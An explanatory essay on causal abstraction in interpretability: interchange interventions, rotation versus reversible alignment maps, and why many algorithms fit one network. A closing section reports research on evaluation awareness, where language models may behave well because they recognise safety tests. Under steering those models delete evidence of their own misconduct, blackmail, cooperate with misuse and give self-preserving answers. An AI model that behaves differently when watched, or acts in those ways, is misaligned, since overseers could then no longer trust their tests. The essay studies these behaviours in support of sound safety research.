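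A learned map could combine the network's belief about the hotel with a separate state that can change the verdict. If the experimenter copied this "hotel state" from an input in which the hotel is open, the verdict would change to "the butler is telling the truth". She would wrongly conclude that the network had relied on its belief about the hotel. A probe would confirm that the network had the belief, but the belief played no part in the verdict.

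Holding the train belief fixed, as we did with Alice's second desire, would not expose this mistake, because the false swap acts directly on the verdict. She should also copy the whole layer from an input that differs only in whether the hotel is open, while keeping any later backup inactive. The copied layer includes every natural effect of that difference up to that point, and copying it requires no learned map that could connect unrelated states. If the verdict changes under the learned swap but not under the whole-layer copy, she has no good reason to think the hotel belief drove it.

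## Small circuits that fit more than one algorithm

Algorithms in which the output has different causes can pass the same interchange intervention test, even in circuits small enough to check every state by hand. Checking every state rules out a faulty search as the source of a wrong answer. In a large network, an experimenter may not notice that a learned map has linked a belief about the hotel to a verdict that the belief never influenced.

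### Two inputs that are always equal

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a circuit with two inputs, X₁ and X₂, each 0 or 1. The other variables copy earlier ones:

X₃ = X₁

X₄ = X₂

X₅ = X₃

The output, X₅, depends only on X₁, because nothing takes X₄ as an input. In the post's setup, the inputs are also always equal, so the circuit receives only (0, 0) or (1, 1).

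The high-level model is a chain in which Y₂ copies Y₁ and Y₃ copies Y₂. It describes the circuit well if Y₁ stands for X₁. The post instead maps Y₁ to X₂, Y₂ to X₃ and Y₃ to X₅. This alignment map seems to attribute the output to the wrong input, so we would want it to fail the formal test, which intervenes on the middle variable of both models and compares the results.

| Input | Intervention | Circuit (X₁ to X₅) | Translated (X₂, X₃, X₅) | Chain (Y₁, Y₂, Y₃) |
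|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | None | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0, 0) | Middle set to 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | None | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | Middle set to 0 | 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

The last two columns agree in every row, so the map passes. The mistake appears only on an input such as (1, 0), where the circuit outputs 1 but the chain reads X₂ and predicts 0.

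One commenter replied that the explanation should state its condition, "x₁ = x₂". Networks often learn shortcuts that work on nearly all the inputs they meet, and we may want to explain their typical behaviour even if someone can construct exceptions. Another commenter pointed out that passing on one set of inputs never guarantees anything about others, because for any circuit that passes, one can build a second that behaves the same on the tested inputs but differently on a new one.

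The post's author agreed that adding the condition would make the predictions correct, but thought the explanation would still misdescribe how the circuit works on (0, 0) and (1, 1). I think this is right if the explanation is that X₂ caused the output. On (1, 1), setting X₂ to 0 while X₁ stays at 1 leaves the output at 1, but setting X₁ to 0 while X₂ stays at 1 changes it to 0. Woodward's account therefore correctly identifies X₁ as the cause. The formal test doesn't, because it never changes one input without the other.

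But the map probably shows nothing about X₂ in particular. When the inputs are equal, "read X₁" and "read X₂" always return the same value, so they are the same rule. The post even suggests treating the two inputs as a single variable. In that case the map shows only that their shared value determined the output, which is true. To attribute the output to X₂ specifically, an experimenter would have to match Y₁ to X₂ alone and allow swaps of X₂ by itself. The map would then fail, because copying X₂ from (1, 1) into (0, 0) would leave the output at 0 where the chain predicts 1.

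An explanation needs to state which inputs it covers, and the choice of inputs limits which causes it can tell apart. Suppose a hotel always closes on the day the morning train stops for the season. If an experimenter tests a network only on inputs that fit this pattern, swapping whole inputs can only change both facts together, so she can't tell which one the network uses. To separate them, she has to invent a case where the hotel is closed and the train is running, but the network may handle such an odd case in a way it never handles ordinary ones.

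### An equality that the circuit never uses

In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues compare two circuits for the hierarchical equality task. Each has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, and must decide whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Let EQ(a, b) be 1 if a and b are equal and 0 if they differ. The first circuit works out the two equalities and compares them:

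B₁ = EQ(A₁, A₂)

B₂ = EQ(A₃, A₄)

C = EQ(B₁, B₂)

The second computes the answer in one step from the four inputs:

D₁ = EQ(A₁, A₂)

D₂ = EQ(EQ(A₁, A₂), EQ(A₃, A₄))

C = D₂

In the second circuit, D₁ also records whether the first pair matches, but nothing reads it. No variable records whether the second pair matches. One can work that out, however, from the final answer and the first equality. This gives a change of variables:

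B₁ = D₁

B₂ = EQ(D₁, D₂)

| D₁ | D₂ | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two circuits' states correspond one to one, so the change of variables loses no information. Geiger and colleagues call an algorithm an abstraction under translation of a system if a one-to-one change of variables turns the system into a model that the algorithm abstracts in the ordinary way. By this definition, the second circuit carries out the first circuit's algorithm.

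The input (1, 1, 1, 0) shows what intervening on the hidden equality involves. The first pair matches and the second does not, so both circuits answer 0. If we set B₁ to 0 in the first circuit, neither pair counts as matching and the answer becomes 1. Setting D₁ to 0 in the second circuit leaves the answer at 0 but moves the circuit from the second row of the table to the fourth, which changes both B₁ and B₂.

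To change B₁ alone, we have to move to the third row, where D₁ is 0 and D₂ is 1. For any input, this means replacing two rules in the second circuit:

| Intervention | New rule for D₁ | New rule for D₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Set B₁ to 1 | D₁ = 1 | D₂ = EQ(A₃, A₄) |
| Set B₁ to 0 | D₁ = 0 | D₂ = 1 − EQ(A₃, A₄) |

This sets D₁ to a constant and also gives D₂ a new rule that ignores the first pair, so it rewrites the step that produces the answer.

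Geiger and colleagues treat abstraction under translation as necessary but not sufficient for carrying out an algorithm. They think that in one sense the second circuit does represent whether the first pair matches. When the pair matches, setting B₁ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 changes the answer in the same way as misjudging the pair would. They conclude that the circuit meets all three of Harding's criteria.

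This example makes it much harder to dismiss the idea that what counts as a cause depends on the choice of variables. B₁ and D₁ always have the same value. Changing that value while holding D₂ fixed has no effect on the answer, but changing it while holding B₂ fixed reverses the answer. Unlike in Alice's case, where the better model added variables that the worse one lacked, both sets of variables here describe exactly the same states of the same circuit. Yet the first equality is a cause under B₁ and B₂ but not under D₁ and D₂.

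The circuit's connections give a reason to prefer one description. We could remove D₁ from the second circuit and it would still answer every question correctly, whereas the first circuit can't work without B₁. In the earlier example where two units both carried p and q, later units responded to the sum or the difference of the activations, so the network used p and q separately. Nothing in the second circuit reads B₂, so it seems wrong to say that the circuit judged the two pairs and compared the results. D₂ might be built from smaller parts that do this, but then the evidence would be those parts, not D₁.

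Allowing only rotations, as DAS does, also rules out this change of variables. Changing B₁ from 0 to 1 has to raise D₂ when the second pair matches and lower it when it doesn't, but a swap along a straight direction always moves D₂ the same way for a given difference between base and source. A layer containing only D₁ and D₂ would therefore fail the test for two equalities under any rotation. The trained network that compared pairs of objects passed this test with a rotation, which is better evidence that it represented the two equalities separately. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that with no limit on the map, almost any network can be matched to any algorithm.

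### Every explanation of a small network

Geiger and colleagues designed their two circuits by hand. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested how often trained networks fit several algorithms by training networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each. It computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true.

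In one search, which started from the network, the researchers listed every possible sub-network and ran each one with everything else removed. 85 of them gave the right answer every time. The researchers then looked for ways to label the units in each of these 85 as logic gates, such as "A and B", that fitted the activations. They found 45,543 labellings, an average of about 536 per sub-network.

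The number is so large partly because one unit can fit several labels. Suppose a unit's activation is 2A + B, which gives four possible values:

| A | B | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

If activations above 0.5 count as "true", the unit computes "A or B". With a threshold of 1.5 it computes "A", and with 2.5 it computes "A and B". The number of possible labelings multiplies with each additional unit, but a label can be used only if later units can be labeled consistently with it.

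The other search started from two algorithms for "exclusive or":

- **Either but not both:** Work out whether at least one input is true and whether at least one is false. Answer "true" if both conditions hold.
- **One without the other:** Work out whether A is true without B and whether B is true without A. Answer "true" if either condition holds.

The researchers tried matching each algorithm's variables to different groups of units and kept the alignment maps with an IIA of 1. They found 159, including some for each algorithm.

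The two totals are evidence of different things. A sub-network that can produce the answer alone may have played no part in producing it in the full network, just as Alice's desire to send e-mail was enough to cause her trip but played no part in it. The labels also came from ordinary runs, without any swaps. Only the 159 maps passed an interchange test, so they are the more serious problem for causal abstraction.

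Even these 159 explanations are not all rival accounts of how the network works. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But both locations can be real steps in one process, as when one layer computes a result and the next passes it on. In Hall's diagram of Alice's case, her wish to talk to her assistant and the activity it sets off are two such steps, so we don't have to choose between them.

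The success of both algorithms is harder to dismiss. Suppose A and B are both false in the base input and both true in the source input. If we copy "at least one input is true" from the source, the first algorithm predicts "true". If we copy either of the second algorithm's variables, the second algorithm predicts "false", because both variables are 0 in both inputs. A network can pass both tests only if the two swaps change its activations in different ways.

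Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on networks trained to compute other logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled sub-networks rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignment maps rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect map, and none had exactly one labelled sub-network.

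When the researchers trained networks of a fixed size to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they went from one gate to four, with no clear change after that. A language model does many things with the same units, so it may have fewer competing explanations than its size suggests. However, a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 sub-networks in its last few layers that could each do the job of those layers on its own.

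Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because many are about equally simple. Méloux and colleagues ask whether one extra unit is reason enough to reject a quite different explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out and to give a causal justification for ignoring them. They also consider no longer requiring a unique explanation, and accepting any that lets us predict and control the network. That may be enough for an engineer, but it doesn't establish which belief produced an answer.

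### Coarser descriptions and rival ones

Some of these explanations can be true together. To help identify them, Sun and Toneva's *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes treating two algorithms as equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other.

If this holds in only one direction, one algorithm is a coarser description of the other. For example, "left equality only" is a coarser description of "both equalities". The two accounts of BERT, one in terms of entailment and one in terms of particular words, are compatible in the same way.

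Neither of the two algorithms for "exclusive or" is a coarser version of the other. Suppose a network's only two hidden units record "A without B" and "B without A". Both units are 0 when A and B are both false and when both are true, so copying unit values between those two inputs can't change the output. Under the first algorithm, "either but not both", copying an intermediate value between those inputs would sometimes change the output. The network therefore carries out the second algorithm but not the first. For a similar reason, a network with units for "at least one input is true" and "at least one is false" carries out the first but not the second.

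Sun and Toneva also developed a method for comparing networks without knowing their algorithms, based on how similar their activations are. They tested it on networks that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms they built sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 networks for each algorithm. On a scale where 1 means that two algorithms can't be told apart by their activations, pairs of sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. The method can therefore detect partial similarity between algorithms as well as a complete match. But it compares whole networks on a task, and would not show which of two algorithms produced a particular answer.

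Differences between explanations can also come from the search. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters continue a repeated sequence. For example, a model should produce "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They used an automatic method to find the connections each model needs, varying how common the words were in the training data. They ran each search three times, which gave 75 sets of connections.

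The sets of connections for rare and common words differed, but the models didn't seem to have a separate method for each. Connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most of the word groups achieved at least 99 percent of the full sets' performance. Swapping internal states between rare and common words also worked. Even repeated searches with words of the same frequency gave different sets, so much of the variety came from which interchangeable connections the search method picked.

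To check that these tests can find a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to copy an answer from the prompt after one cue and to give a memorised answer after another. In six of these networks, disabling components confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts, and the method then found differences in both the connections and what they did. The main result leaves open whether rare and common words are handled differently at particular positions in the text or by particular features within a component.

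Li and colleagues tried to determine which of two algorithms a trained GPT-2 model used. Its task can be written as "(A and B) or C" or as "(A or C) and (B or C)", which always give the same answer. The model learned only from inputs and correct answers, so it could have used either. When they sorted the inputs by which swaps worked, the two groups differed in whether "A and B" was true. They then searched for a state that recorded this and found one with near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Sorting the inputs again with an earlier, less accurate state for "A and B" led them to a state for A. They conclude that the model uses the first formula and not the second.

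This is good evidence that the first formula describes the model. It is weaker evidence against the second, since the network that Méloux and colleagues studied had perfect maps for two rival algorithms. The experimenter should search just as hard for states recording "A or C" and "B or C". The two formulas' predictions differ if, for example, only B is true in the base and only C is true in the source. Copying "A or C" should then change the answer from "false" to "true", while copying "A and B" should leave it "false".

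If both searches succeed, the model may contain both sets of states, and we would still want to know which set produced a particular answer. If the sets occupy separate parts of the network, the experimenter can treat them like Alice's two desires, changing one while holding the other at its values from the original run. If they share activations, the experimenter may be unable to change one without changing the other, and would then have to find out which set the later parts of the network use, as with the two equality circuits.

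## Untrained networks that pass the test

No rotation can turn the one-step equality circuit into the circuit that compares two pairs, but a more general change of variables can. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove that, under a few assumptions, if the interchange test allows any reversible change of variables, a network that solves a task passes as carrying out every algorithm for that task. In their experiments, even some untrained networks with random weights got perfect scores on the test.

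### What the theorem assumes

The theorem concerns alignment maps that translate each layer's activations into new coordinates and back again without loss. Some coordinates stand for the algorithm's variables and the rest are spare. The experimenter swaps coordinates as in DAS, using only values that come from real runs. She has no freedom over the inputs and outputs, because the network's highest-scoring answer always counts as its answer. According to the theorem, some map of this kind makes every swap come out as the algorithm predicts, provided that:

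1. One could number all the possible inputs, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts, which are finite strings from a finite vocabulary, and of digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer retains enough to identify the input. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost certain for a transformer, the usual design for language models, when its weights are random and one ignores rounding. In their small trained network, 1.28 million random inputs produced no duplicates.
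3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would make the network give it. The last step of a language model can make certain words impossible to choose, but this seems to be rare in practice.
4. The network is large enough for the algorithm. Each variable can have its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task. A map has no effect when there is no swap, since it only translates the activations and then translates them back, so it cannot correct a network that gives wrong answers.

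A large language model plausibly meets the first four conditions, and it meets the fifth on any task it has mastered.

### A map that contains the answers

The proof builds the map layer by layer, but a single swap shows how it works. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network adding 27 and 64 uses a variable for the carry. The map gives one layer two coordinates, one for the carry and one spare. Each sum gets its own number, which the map writes into both coordinates. If 27 + 64 is number 1 and 18 + 11 is number 2, their states become (1, 1) and (2, 2).

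Each coordinate now identifies the whole sum, so the carry coordinate contains enough information to work out the carry. If we copy that coordinate from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64, we get (2, 1). No sum produces this pair, because every sum has the same number in both places. The map still has to translate (2, 1) back into activations, and nothing so far determines which ones. The algorithm predicts 81, so we can choose a map that translates (2, 1) into activations that make the network answer 81.

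| Coordinates | Origin | Algorithm's answer | Activations the map returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 27 + 64, unaltered | 91 | Those of 27 + 64 |
| (2, 2) | 18 + 11, unaltered | 29 | Those of 18 + 11 |
| (2, 1) | 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11 | 81 | Very close to those of 50 + 31 |
| (1, 2) | 18 + 11 with the carry from 27 + 64 | 39 | Very close to those of 20 + 19 |

The map needs a different set of activations for every mixture, and there are always enough. If some activations clearly produce the answer 81, all activations close enough to them do too, so there are infinitely many that no real sum produces. The full proof repeats the construction for every layer and every combination of swaps, then extends the map to activations that never occur.

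Such a map is a lookup table filled in with the algorithm's predictions. Under the false hypothesis that a missing carry lowers the answer by 7, the entry for (2, 1) would have to make the network output 84, which activations close to those of 50 + 34 would do. Whether the swap succeeds doesn't depend on how the network adds. Checking that the altered activations look natural may not expose the map either, because they can be arbitrarily close to those of a real sum.

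For the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, the table for a single variable would also need 99,990,000 entries for mixed pairs. This size is why it matters whether anyone could find such a map in practice.

### Tests on trained and untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues repeated the equality experiment on a network with three hidden layers of 16 units. They compared maps that use whole units, rotations, or a reversible neural network. The reversible network can bend and stretch the space of activations, but only in ways that can be undone. They trained each map on up to 1.28 million swaps and tested it on new ones.

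In the trained network, rotations gave much the same results as before, with a worse fit in later layers. With the reversible maps, "both equalities" and "left equality only" fitted nearly perfectly in all three layers. The third layer apparently still contained traces of the original inputs that a flexible map could use but a rotation could not. A researcher using the reversible maps would therefore have missed the evidence that the network computes the equalities early and combines them later.

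The most flexible map also reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of over 80 percent on networks with random weights. These networks could not compare pairs of objects, so the map must have supplied much of that ability.

In the other main experiment, the researchers gave Pythia models (31 million to 410 million parameters) the task that GPT-2 solved with its name movers. After a sentence has named Mary and John, "John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". The hypothesised algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. The researchers swapped half the coordinates in a middle layer.

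Only the two larger models learned the task, but with a reversible map, the algorithm fitted untrained models of all four sizes perfectly. Even though the two smaller models still could not do the task after training, the algorithm fitted them too, but less well. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, the activations of these small models become too similar for the map to extract the necessary information.

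When the experiment was repeated on five versions of the largest model, each trained from a different random starting point, the search found no good map for one version that had learned the task. In the smallest untrained model, the map's error hardly changed for thousands of training steps and then suddenly dropped. Someone who stopped before the drop would have concluded that the algorithm did not fit.

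The theorem does not cover the untrained models, because they violate the fifth assumption. The algorithm is also not an abstraction of them, despite the perfect IIA, because their ordinary answers do not match the algorithm's. Swapping between two copies of the same prompt would reveal the mismatch, but IIA is usually averaged over pairs of different prompts. As with the gender hypothesis, checking unaltered runs is enough to catch the error.

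That check is no help with a network that has mastered its task, and one of the less prominent experiments in the paper is more troubling for this reason. The input was three pairs of objects. Let L, M and R be true if the left, middle and right pairs match. Two algorithms always give the same correct answer:

(L and M) or (M and R)

M and (L or R)

The researchers knew which algorithm the network used, because they had trained it so that swapping fixed groups of units in its second layer had the effects predicted by "(L and M) or (M and R)". In that layer, rotations fitted this algorithm perfectly but scored only about 0.75 for "M and (L or R)". In another network, trained to use "M and (L or R)", rotations again fitted the right algorithm perfectly but scored about 0.65 for the wrong one. Reversible maps fitted both algorithms almost perfectly in both networks.

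Suppose only the left pair matches in the base input and only the middle pair matches in the source. If we copy M from the source, the wrong algorithm, "M and (L or R)", predicts "true". The right algorithm computes "L and M" and "M and R", which are both false in both inputs. If the layer recorded only those two values, its activations would be identical in both runs and no swap could change the answer. To make the wrong algorithm fit, the map must have relied on differences between the inputs that the right algorithm doesn't use.

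### Why rotations are harder to fool

A rotation cannot encode a lookup table. A swap along fixed directions always makes the same change for a given difference between base and source, so the experimenter cannot pick a separate destination for each mixture. The swap succeeds only if the later layers already respond to those directions in the right way. The result can still be misleading, because a linear map can also join two unrelated directions into what Sutter and colleagues later called a parasite feature.

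Simpler maps also work better as training proceeds, probably because the network learns to compute what the map would otherwise have to compute. Suppose each object in the equality task is a single number. The difference w − x is 0 for a matching pair and either positive or negative for a pair that does not match.

| w | x | w − x | max(0, w − x) + max(0, x − w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
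| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

Along the direction w − x, the matching pair lies between the two non-matching pairs, so no single threshold separates "match" from "no match". If the network represents only w and x, separating them takes a nonlinear map. Once training has produced one unit that computes max(0, w − x) and another that computes max(0, x − w), a threshold on their sum separates the cases, and a rotation can find that direction.

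The results for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model fit this explanation. The model began to learn the name task at around training step 3,000. A reversible map with eight layers scored almost perfectly throughout, even before training. Maps with one or two layers scored perfectly only later in training, and rotations came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. Rotation scores roughly followed the model's accuracy.

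Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues take this as a sign that a rotation may also learn part of the task. Another possible reason is that some swaps replace a faulty state with a better one, as may have happened with Alpaca.

Geiger and colleagues had already tested DAS on random networks in their 2023 paper. They froze networks with random weights, which scored 50% on the equality task, the same as chance. Each input had 16 numbers. When the hidden layer was small, DAS could not raise the IIA at all, but the IIA rose as they made the layer orders of magnitude larger than the input. They had expected this, because a larger random layer gives DAS more accidental structure to search. With enough random units, some combination will behave roughly like the sum in the table.

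Geiger and colleagues conclude that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. That conclusion supports their result for trained equality networks, which had only 16 or 32 units per layer. It is weaker evidence about language models, whose layers are much wider. For language models, the low scores for rotations on untrained Pythia models are more reassuring, though they come from one task.

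### Rocks that run programs

Philosophers faced a similar problem decades ago. In 1967, Hilary Putnam proposed that a physical system carries out a computation if we can map its states to the computation's states so that the two go through matching sequences. As Geiger and colleagues recount in their paper on computational explanation, Putnam himself (in 1988) and John Searle (in 1992) argued that such accounts make computation trivial.

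Suppose a program passes through state A, then B, then A again, while a rock in the sun warms from 10 to 11 to 12 degrees. If we label 10 and 12 degrees "A" and 11 degrees "B", the rock has run the program. For any other program of the same length, we could choose labels under which the rock has run that program instead.

David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that a system must also have the right causal structure, a requirement that causal abstraction makes precise. He described computations whose state has several components, and required the system to have a part for each component, with the parts affecting one another as the components do. The rock does not qualify because it has only one temperature, and the labels don't specify what would have happened if the program had been in a different state.

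The theorem shows that causal structure does not solve the problem if we can choose the parts freely. The maps in the proof give the right result for every swap, whereas the labels on the rock describe only what happened. Geiger and colleagues therefore call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument.

The result is narrower than the older argument in other respects. It doesn't apply to rocks, because the system must already give the right answers and keep every input distinct. It shows that a network carries out every algorithm for the task it solves, not every computation. It also covers only interventions that copy values from real runs.

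A defender of Chalmers could object that the coordinates in the proof are not parts of the network, since each one depends on a whole layer. If only whole units counted as parts, the theorem would not apply. But this rule would also exclude p and q in the earlier example, which had entirely separate effects even though they shared both hidden units. We need a rule that allows simple mixtures of units and excludes lookup tables, and Chalmers's requirement does not provide one.

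### Learning the map, and controlling the network

One reply is that the theorem proves only that a map exists. Sutter and colleagues agree that the proof needs perfect information about the network and amounts to extreme overfitting. The proof doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited examples or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

Their experiments partly support this reply. None of the kinds of map they tested scored much above 50 percent for the algorithm that stores the first object's identity, although the theorem suggests that a suitable map exists. A reversible map trained on only 1,000 swaps scored over 99 percent on those same swaps, so it could memorise a small set. When trained on the full 1.28 million, it did not exceed 55 percent even on its training swaps.

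The activations suggest why. In the first layer, the distance between the closest two inputs with different pairs of equalities was about 20 times the distance between the closest two with the same pair. In the input, it was only about twice as large. The network had nearly erased the differences between objects, so a map would have to magnify tiny distances to recover them. This supports the earlier conclusion that the trained network had replaced the objects with the relations between them.

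In the main experiment, the test sentences were new, but their names had also appeared in the map's training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, the reversible map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter Pythia model but still worked perfectly on the trained one. The map for the untrained model had probably memorised how to produce each name.

Reversible networks could not learn a map for the first object's identity, but they did learn maps for the other algorithms, including the wrong algorithm for the three pairs, and those maps worked on new swaps. Geiger and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the maps the theorem guarantees.

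They also see some good news in the theorem, which they compare to a 1970 result by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby that any good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Such results let us infer something about a system's inner structure from its success. The proof likewise gives a method for controlling a network in the terms of any algorithm for its task. The interventions are modular, so an experimenter can change one variable without changing the others.

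In a later version of the paper, they are more cautious about control, adding that the recipe may not be feasible in practice and that results like these do not tell us how the system represents anything. They had treated abstraction under translation as only a necessary condition for implementing an algorithm, but they are now inclined to accept it as an adequate account of implementation. On this view, the network does implement all these algorithms, but most of them do little to explain what it does.

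Controlling a network's output in this way does not show which belief the network used. In the addition example, the experimenter gets 81 by putting the network in nearly the state that 50 + 31 produces, and "the carry" is only her name for this operation. Similarly, someone who can get Alice's employer to order her to the office can control whether she goes, but learns nothing about why she went on the morning when nobody ordered her.

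### How complex may a map be?

Sutter and colleagues describe the choice of map as a dilemma. Linear maps may miss variables that the network stores in some other form, but if we allow any reversible map, every algorithm for the task will fit. They know of no principled way to choose a point in between.

A search limited to linear maps can miss a variable that a network stores in a non-linear form. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, that learned to repeat a list of symbols. The direction of an activation pattern encoded the symbol, and the pattern's size encoded the symbol's position in the list. If the same symbol appeared twice, both occurrences lay along the same line, so no rotation could give each position its own coordinates. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable stored in a non-linear form in a large language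 model that had gone through ordinary training. But most researchers had searched only with linear maps, which would tend to miss one.

Researchers had a similar debate about probes. A complex probe may learn to compute the quantity it is meant to read, while a simple one may miss it. Some proposed testing each probe on arbitrary labels to see how much it could memorise, and others proposed measuring how accuracy rises with complexity. According to Sutter and colleagues, the debate was never settled. They recommend using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise comparing complexity with accuracy in some way. They lean towards linear maps because of their own results, but say they cannot formally justify this preference.

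*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three measures that reduce the problem without removing it. The first is to require constructive abstraction, in which groups of low-level variables cannot overlap. The second is to penalise maps that hide a causal influence by assuming it is absent. The third is to intervene on several variables at once, which can reveal interactions that single swaps miss.

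An experimenter can also extend the earlier control, which fitted the same kind of map to hypotheses known to be false, by using the same amount of data to fit the map to an untrained copy of the network, or to a rival algorithm in a network she has trained to use a different one. The reversible maps scored so high on both tests that their high scores are not evidence of how a network reached its answers. Rotations were much more informative, because they distinguished the right algorithm from the wrong one for the three pairs and fitted the Pythia model well only after it had learned the task.

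## Whether a model acted on the belief that it was being tested

A language model may behave well in a safety test because it has good values, because it has recognised the test, or both. Developers need to know which, since a model that behaved well because it recognised the test might behave worse in real use. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it called the model its most aligned yet. But Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, could not rule out that its low rate of deception was partly due to recognising the tests.

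Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they may also recognise one without mentioning it. Researchers have therefore looked for a model's internal representation of "this is a test", changed it, and measured how the model's behaviour changed. They have mostly used activation steering, which means adding or subtracting a fixed vector from the activations during a run.

### Turning down "this is a test"

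Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports an experiment with 100 invented situations that gave the model a chance to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Without steering, the model wrote that it suspected a test more than 80 percent of the time and never took the unethical action.

The researchers chose 14 vectors that might represent such suspicions. They made four by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another. For example, they subtracted the activations for a prompt about an AI talking to a user from those for a prompt about an AI undergoing a test. The other ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many directions that researchers can label. The labels included "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream".

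Subtracting any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. The most effective ones raised the rate of unethical actions from 0 to 8 or 9 percent, while most raised it to between 1 and 5 percent or left it at 0. As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random features of the same size as the chosen ones. Subtracting these reduced talk of tests less and produced no unethical actions. The model's predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, acted unethically about 11 percent of the time without steering.

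The control is good evidence that a disturbance of this size is not enough on its own to make the model misbehave. But a vector might combine recognition of tests with ethical caution, in which case subtracting it would weaken both. Anthropic could not rule this out but considered it unlikely, because the paired prompts did not mention good or bad behaviour. Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one case, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which was unusual even for misbehaviour in these scenarios.

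The effect also depended on the test. In 50 situations that tempted the model to sabotage research, steering produced at most a few unethical actions. In a test about financial crime, it produced none.

To test whether these representations affect behaviour without steering, the researchers examined 1,000 ordinary responses from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that did not mention a test, the activations of four features predicted slightly better than chance which ones were unethical. This is weak evidence of such an effect, because situations that look more artificial may also be less tempting.

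### Smaller effects in later models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models with different vectors and tests. Many of the tests were automated audits, in which another AI model set up a situation, interacted with the tested model and scored its behaviour.

| Model | Effect of steering away from "this is a test" |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Slightly more blackmail in one test, no change in two others, and modestly more misbehaviour in audits |
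| Claude Opus 4.6 | Almost no misbehaviour in the same three tests, but more cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions in audits |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Moderately more misbehaviour in audits, mostly cooperation with misuse |

Anthropic found that steering Opus 4.5 with random features also increased misbehaviour in audits, though by less. Some of the effect therefore probably came from steering itself and not from the meaning of the vectors.

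Opus 4.6 may have kept behaving well under steering because it still recognised the test. In the blackmail test, steering almost stopped the model from mentioning tests. But Anthropic also looked for unspoken recognition, using a tool that describes activations in words, and found that signs of it remained fairly common.

Even if steering had removed all recognition of the test, continued good behaviour would not rule out that recognition had played a part before. Like Alice, the model might have had a second sufficient reason, such as the belief that blackmail is wrong.

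For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used control vectors that more closely resembled the vectors of interest. It built them from pairs of similar sentences with no ethical content, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving. These had smaller effects, or none that it could distinguish from chance. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had only modestly affected its behaviour so far.

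### Adding the belief

Researchers can also steer a model towards the belief that it is being tested. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports steering Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B both towards and away from this belief. Steering away from it barely changed the model's rate of self-preserving answers. Steering towards it lowered the rate from 56.7 to 39.9 percent, while the share of responses with words suggesting awareness of a test rose from 0.8 to 5.2 percent.

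This difference makes sense if the model rarely suspected it was being tested to begin with. Adding a belief can show what the model would do if it had that belief, but not that the belief influenced its original answers.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six models using a direction built from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. In every model, the direction helped distinguish test questions from real conversations. But it barely predicted which test questions would lead the model to mention a test, with correlations below 0.19 in every layer.

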